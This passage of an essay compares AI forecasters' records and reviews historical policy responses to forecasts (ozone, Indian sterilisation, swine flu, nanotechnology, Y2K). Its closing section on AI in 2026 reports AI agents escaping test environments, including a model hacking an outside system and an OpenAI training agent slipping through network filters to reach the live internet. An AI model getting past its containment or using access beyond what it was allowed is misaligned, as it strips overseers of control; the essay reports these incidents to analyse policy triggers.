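Narayanan and Kapoor made fewer predictions that anyone can check soon. Their forecast covers decades, so slow economic change in 2026 cannot confirm it. A sudden jump in productivity could count against it, but Narayanan makes an exception for a discontinuity such as self-improvement. The other side predicts that same event, so the exception makes the forecast harder to test.

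Their essay also made the more testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. The Forecasting Research Institute continuously compares AI and human forecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model had 0.101, where lower is better. From the trend, the institute projected that AI would catch up around the end of 2026. The prediction would be refuted if AI clearly outperformed teams of people, but not if it only matched individuals.

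Narayanan and Kapoor have done worse at forecasting AI's abilities. The forecast about scientific discovery that they shared with the *AI 2027* team already looks much too slow. They have done better at forecasting who would have access to powerful models, since open models have stayed within months of the leading models.

### Abilities and their effects

AI's abilities have grown faster than its measurable effects on the economy. In November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on text from the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times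 as fast.

The data cover only 13 models over four years, so the steeper line depends on a handful of points. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the line should flatten when the backlog runs out, but if AI's own research caused the drop in loss, the line may get steeper. Loss also doesn't measure whatever reinforcement learning adds.

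National statistics show much less change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. Todd and most of the panel had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point.

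Forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities do not always overestimate its effects. Those on the panel underestimated both AI's abilities and how quickly people would adopt it. According to Todd, most expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Forecasts for the economy as a whole were about right.

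Those who expected AI's effects too soon were mostly individuals making bold public claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. The prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true. The other four were wrong, including the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site does not name its authors, and it chooses the most prominent predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. The annual *State of AI Report* (2026) makes about ten predictions a year and counts 33 of 69 as fully correct. Some of the failed predictions were only early. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by the end of 2025. It did not, but it came to write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever AI executives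 promise in six months will take between six and 18 months.

Experts can also mispredict the results of controlled experiments. In 2025 METR had experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in software they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Economists had predicted that AI would shorten the work by 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers by 38 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models do seem to speed programmers up, so a forecaster who had treated the first result as permanent would probably have been wrong within a year.

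Tests leave out part of programmers' work, which helps explain the gap between AI's abilities and its effects. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half the AI-written changes that passed a standard test. Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models also lack some of the basic learning ability that people use in their jobs. A model can therefore solve a famous problem and still be a poor replacement for an office worker. If models acquire that learning ability, their economic effects could grow faster than the record so far suggests.

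### Questions the record cannot answer

None of these scores are for forecasts of an endpoint, and a good record of forecasting benchmarks is weak evidence that someone can predict how long industries will take to reorganise or whether people will stay in control. Lifland and Kokotajlo's pace calculation has the same limit, because it compares 2025 with the part of the scenario that extended existing trends, while the endpoint depends on the part in which AI does the research.

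The tournament's next group of questions falls due in 2030, and one is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and direct robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

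Even those results will leave more doubt about which forecaster to trust than people may hope. Suppose an observer trusts Erdil and Kokotajlo equally, and takes their probabilities of AI surpassing every expert before 2029 to be 20 and 50 per cent. If it happens, the observer should favour Kokotajlo by 0.5 to 0.2, or about 71 per cent to 29. If it does not, the observer should favour Erdil by 0.8 to 0.5, or about 62 per cent to 38. A government that waited until 2029 to find out who was right would still be fairly unsure, and would have waited too long if Kokotajlo was right.

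## What happened when governments acted on forecasts, or declined to

A government that knew whose forecasts to trust would still have to decide how to act on them. Whether a policy was wise does not depend only on whether the forecast behind it came true. Someone who buys fire insurance has not made a mistake if the house never burns down, and a town that correctly expects a flood can still build its wall in the wrong place. Judging a policy requires knowing what people could have known at the time, what else they could have done, and what drawbacks the policy had.

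Forecasts about the ozone layer, population growth, swine flu and molecular nanotechnology are useful to compare because they are on record, governments responded to them differently, and enough time has passed to see the results. But these are famous cases, and four are too few to show how often acting on a forecast helps.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of overreacting, and accepted only four as false alarms. About a third were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. They counted a case as a false alarm only if good evidence later showed that the danger did not exist, so an unsettled case could never qualify. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that their criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The 88 cases are also a list of complaints,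 and nobody has sampled from all the precautions that governments have taken, so the list can't be used to estimate how often precautions are false alarms.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

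Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges from the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone caused by CFCs. But chemists had measured the reactions in the laboratory, and instruments on balloons soon detected CFCs in the stratosphere at about the expected heights. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone, with a range of 2 to 20 per cent.

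Two years later the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, which had accounted for roughly half the country's use. Pump sprays and other propellants worked about as well and often cost less. The government did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators, where they had no such easy substitute.

The Academy's estimate of the eventual loss then fell from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. A government that followed the latest figure would have relaxed just before three British scientists reported, in 1985, that the ozone layer above their Antarctic station had become about a third thinner in spring than in earlier decades. Nobody had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the extreme polar cold. The 1974 warning was right about the cause, but forecasters had been badly wrong about where and how fast the damage would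 appear.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and to review the science regularly. After those reviews, governments replaced the cut with a complete phase-out, and in 1990 the richer countries agreed to help poorer ones pay for it.

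Ozone-destroying chemicals above the Antarctic have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In the 2022 scientific assessment, researchers expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

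The ozone hole's size in a single year can overstate or understate recovery. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. The US government's atmospheric scientists attributed its size to unusual winds, and a NASA researcher quoted by NOAA (2026) said it could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. Distinguishing recovery from the effects of weather therefore takes decades of measurements. In September, WMO warned that the ability to make these measurements was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

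### Famine forecasts and India's sterilisation campaign

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs". A year earlier, William and Paul Paddock had proposed in *Famine 1975!* that the United States stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India.

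Some evidence supported the forecasts. India's harvests had failed in 1965 and 1966, its population was growing by more than 2 per cent a year, and it depended on American grain. But Ehrlich and the Paddocks were extending trends in population and food production, with no tested explanation of why the food trend could not change. Indian farmers had already begun to plant new high-yielding wheat, and the country's wheat harvest roughly doubled from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 24 million in 1971. Famines killed a few million people worldwide in the 1970s, far fewer than forecast.

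India's family-planning programme began in 1952, before the famine forecasts, but the forecasts added to foreign pressure for faster results. In the mid-1960s President Johnson had released food aid in small instalments while pressing India on farming and birth control.

The coercion came after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, suspending civil liberties. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, promoted mass sterilisation. Officials received quotas and met them by withholding salaries, permits and ration cards, and in some places police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised about 2.7 million people in the year to March 1976 and 8.3 million the next year, nearly twice the national target. An official inquiry recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

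Voters removed Gandhi's government in March 1977, partly out of anger at the campaign, and sterilisations fell below a million the next year. Indian women were then having about five children on average. The average continued to fall without mass coercion and reached two by about 2020. The campaign would have been wrong even if the famine forecast had been accurate, because the government could have grown more food and lowered the birth rate by less brutal means.

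### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 an unfamiliar influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. Blood tests showed that the virus had spread among more than 200 recruits, although *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* describes the illness as mostly mild. The virus resembled the one from 1918, which killed 546,000 Americans according to the estimate in *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*.

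Scientists had several reasons to fear a pandemic. Few people under 50 had any immunity to the virus. As far as anyone knew, a new strain had always led to a major epidemic. Some researchers also believed that pandemics occurred roughly every eleven years and that the next one was due, but they based this on only a handful of past pandemics.

The US Center for Disease Control (CDC) called its vaccine advisers together on 10 March. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later reconstructed the meeting for the government, report in their chapter *Sencer Decides* that most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent. None argued for a number aloud. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" and recommending enough vaccine for everyone in the country.

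Hansen and Tickner put the economic cost of the 1957 pandemic in the United States at $7 billion and that of the 1968 pandemic at $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, a programme costing $137 million, the government's estimate, would pay for itself if the chance of a pandemic as bad as 1957 was above about 4 per cent, or above about 7 per cent for one like 1968. Both thresholds lie within the range of the advisers' unspoken estimates. The programme was therefore a bargain by some advisers' estimates and a waste by others', but they never found this out.

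They also left open what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of injecting it, a question raised by Russell Alexander, one of the advisers. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travellers could spread the virus faster than that. But only manufacturing faced an immediate deadline, since the vaccine was grown in eggs and the industry was about to slaughter its roosters. Sencer combined the decisions on manufacturing and vaccination, and President Ford announced the programme on 24 March.

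Manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for injuries. When injections began in October, nobody had found another outbreak. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, report that health workers vaccinated 45 million people, about a fifth of the population, in ten weeks. Doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. About one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000 developed it, compared with fewer than one in a million of the unvaccinated. The government halted the programme on 16 December, and the pandemic never came. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

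Sencer, who lost his job over the programme, and Millar, who ran it, still defended it thirty years later, arguing that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. Sencer had similarly argued in his memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness," but that comparison left out illness caused by the vaccine itself. Hansen and Tickner classify the programme as a false alarm but doubt that it was obviously wrong given what scientists knew.

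Making the vaccine was easier to defend than starting injections as soon as it was ready. Neustadt and Fineberg argue in *Reflections* that Sencer could have prepared the vaccine but held off injections until a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Sceptical state officials told them they could have vaccinated people within two months of such a trigger. That might have been too slow for a fast-moving virus, but it would have spared the people whom the vaccine harmed for no benefit.

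### Molecular nanotechnology

Drexler supported his 1986 forecast of molecular assemblers with calculations and an analogy to living cells. Cells already build proteins molecule by molecule, so he argued that engineers could eventually design machines to build other things the same way, including copies of themselves, a possibility Joy feared.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that the machines could not work because an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to handle atoms individually and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler answered that the design needed no such fingers because it would bring whole reactive molecules together, as enzymes do. In a final exchange in December 2003, Smalley asked how enzyme-like machines could make materials such as steel or silicon, given that enzymes work in water. Neither could settle the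 matter by experiment.

That same week President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. An earlier version would have required a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's subject. The final act instead required a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, a broader topic that includes molecules arranging themselves, as soap molecules do in the skin of a bubble.

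The study committee considered Drexler's ideas and reported in 2006 that researchers could make theoretical calculations about the systems he proposed but could not reliably predict their speed, error rates or efficiency. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The committee therefore left the possibility open but gave regulators no reason to act on it.

Regulators turned to the nanoparticles that companies were already selling. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended treating nanoparticles as new chemicals, because a substance can behave differently when its particles are very small. Four years later, researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation when injected into mice. The European Union required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials from 2013 and asked chemical manufacturers for specific safety data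 on them from 2020.

Forty years after the forecast, nobody has built an assembler. The decision not to regulate assemblers was sensible given what people knew at the time, since no laboratory had completed even the early steps and a study cost very little. The decision would have looked much worse if Smalley had been wrong and the machines had arrived by 2010, because no government had rules ready.

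### When a heeded warning looks false

A forecast is called self-defeating if people prevent what it predicts. Such a warning looks false afterwards, but there are sometimes ways to check whether it was right.

The best-known example is the Year 2000 problem. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned of failures in banks, power stations and hospitals, and companies and governments spent years repairing their software. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion. When New Year's Day passed without major failures, many people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

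The quiet day showed very little about systems that engineers had repaired. A bank with new software would have opened normally whether or not its old software would have failed. The useful evidence comes from systems that nobody had repaired:

- Engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program. Many did so before 2000 and saw real failures.
- Some faults escaped the repairs. In northern England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome.
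- Countries such as Italy and Russia had prepared much less, yet reported few serious problems. This suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, though these countries also relied less on old software and could use repairs that others had developed.

Taken together, the evidence suggests that the fault was real and that fixing some systems after they failed would have been cheaper.

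The same test works for the other cases. Vaccination cannot explain why swine flu disappeared in 1976, because four fifths of Americans and nearly everyone abroad went unvaccinated, and no outbreak occurred anywhere that winter. Ehrlich cannot credit new crops with averting the famine he forecast, because he considered emergency programmes in his forecast and predicted they would fail. The ozone warning passes the test because scientists can still measure the chlorine and calculate how much ozone it would have destroyed at higher levels.

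Forecasters can make the test easier by giving two probabilities in advance, one for what will happen if the government acts and one for what will happen if it does not, but few do. Without them, if an AI company adopts strict controls and has no accidents, both its critics and its supporters will feel vindicated.

### Comparing the four cases

Four features help explain why some of these decisions turned out better than others.

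| Case | Tested mechanism | Measurable early signs | Reversible measures | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, in the laboratory | CFC and ozone levels | Yes | Chemical companies and their customers, later richer governments |
| Population | No, only trends | Harvests and birth rates | No, in most cases | Mainly poor Indians |
| Swine flu | In part: the virus spread between people, but pandemic cycles were a guess | New infections | The programme, but not the injections | Taxpayers and people harmed by the vaccine |
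| Nanotechnology | No | None for assemblers, toxicity tests for particles | Yes | Taxpayers and makers of particles |

Anyone who already knows how four cases turned out can find features that fit the outcomes, so the table is more useful as a list of questions than as a formula.

Estimates of ozone loss rose and fell several times, but governments had a reason to continue acting because the basic chemistry had been tested and nobody had found a mistake in it. The population forecast relied entirely on a trend, so it had no support once farmers broke that trend.

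Early signs help only if officials are prepared to change course because of them. India's wheat harvest had doubled by 1971, yet the sterilisation campaign reached its height five years later. In 1976, American officials watched for swine flu all summer and found none, but they began vaccinating people anyway because they had never agreed what its absence would mean.

Reversible measures limit the damage from a bad forecast. The United States could have allowed CFC sprays again within a year if the chemistry had been wrong, but few sterilised men could have had the operation undone. Some measures are harder to reverse than they look. The encryption controls of the 1990s, for example, left weak codes in software after the rules had ended.

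Who bears the burden of early action affects both whether governments act and how badly they can go wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* observes that the costs of prevention are usually visible and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing are spread out and come later. That gives companies a reason to resist early action, as CFC manufacturers did until they saw that they could sell replacements. In India, the people who bore the burden could not resist until the election. Early action was easier to abuse there because the people ordering it had little to lose from it.

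### AI in 2026

The warning that humans could permanently lose control of AI has more tested evidence behind it than the forecasts about assemblers or famine did, but less than the ozone warning did. AI agents have broken out of test environments, which shows that an AI system can get past its controls. Researchers have not tested the further steps to a permanent loss of control, and they cannot calculate the outcome as chemists could calculate ozone loss from the two chlorine reactions.

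There are many early signs, but no agreement about which ones should change policy. In August, for example, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company accidentally left it with internet access (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). OpenAI has said it will press for compatible international ways to measure capabilities and decide when development should slow or stop. Until these exist, officials are in much the same position as Sencer's advisers, who had plenty of information but hadn't agreed on what should trigger action.

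Most proposed restrictions could be lifted later, but a company that loses its lead may not regain it. Developers and their customers would bear the costs first, and a company that slows down alone loses more than one that slows down with its rivals. In August, OpenAI put the computing cost of its new safety monitoring at about 20 per cent, while Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The federal government did little to even out these costs between companies. Its review of new models was voluntary, and it had not published the details, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

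The clearest decision to stop came the following month. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the company's network filters and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company wanted to confirm the repair and test the system further before resuming. The pause ended on 1 October.

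OpenAI paused in response to an incident, so the pause is weak evidence that a company would stop because of a forecast. The case was also unusually easy by the four features: engineers knew how the agent had got out, they had a clear sign that something was wrong, they could restart the work, and the company itself bore most of the burden. Limits on future systems would have to rely on evidence much harder to interpret.

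OpenAI's pause shows one way to connect a forecast to a decision. OpenAI had written down beforehand why it considered the training safe, including the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, so it had a specific reason to stop when that assumption failed. Alexander asked for something similar in 1976, when he wanted to know what evidence would change the plan. The method works only if the first failure is small enough to recover from. Here the agent reached a public chatbot service, and OpenAI had eleven days to look for other gaps.
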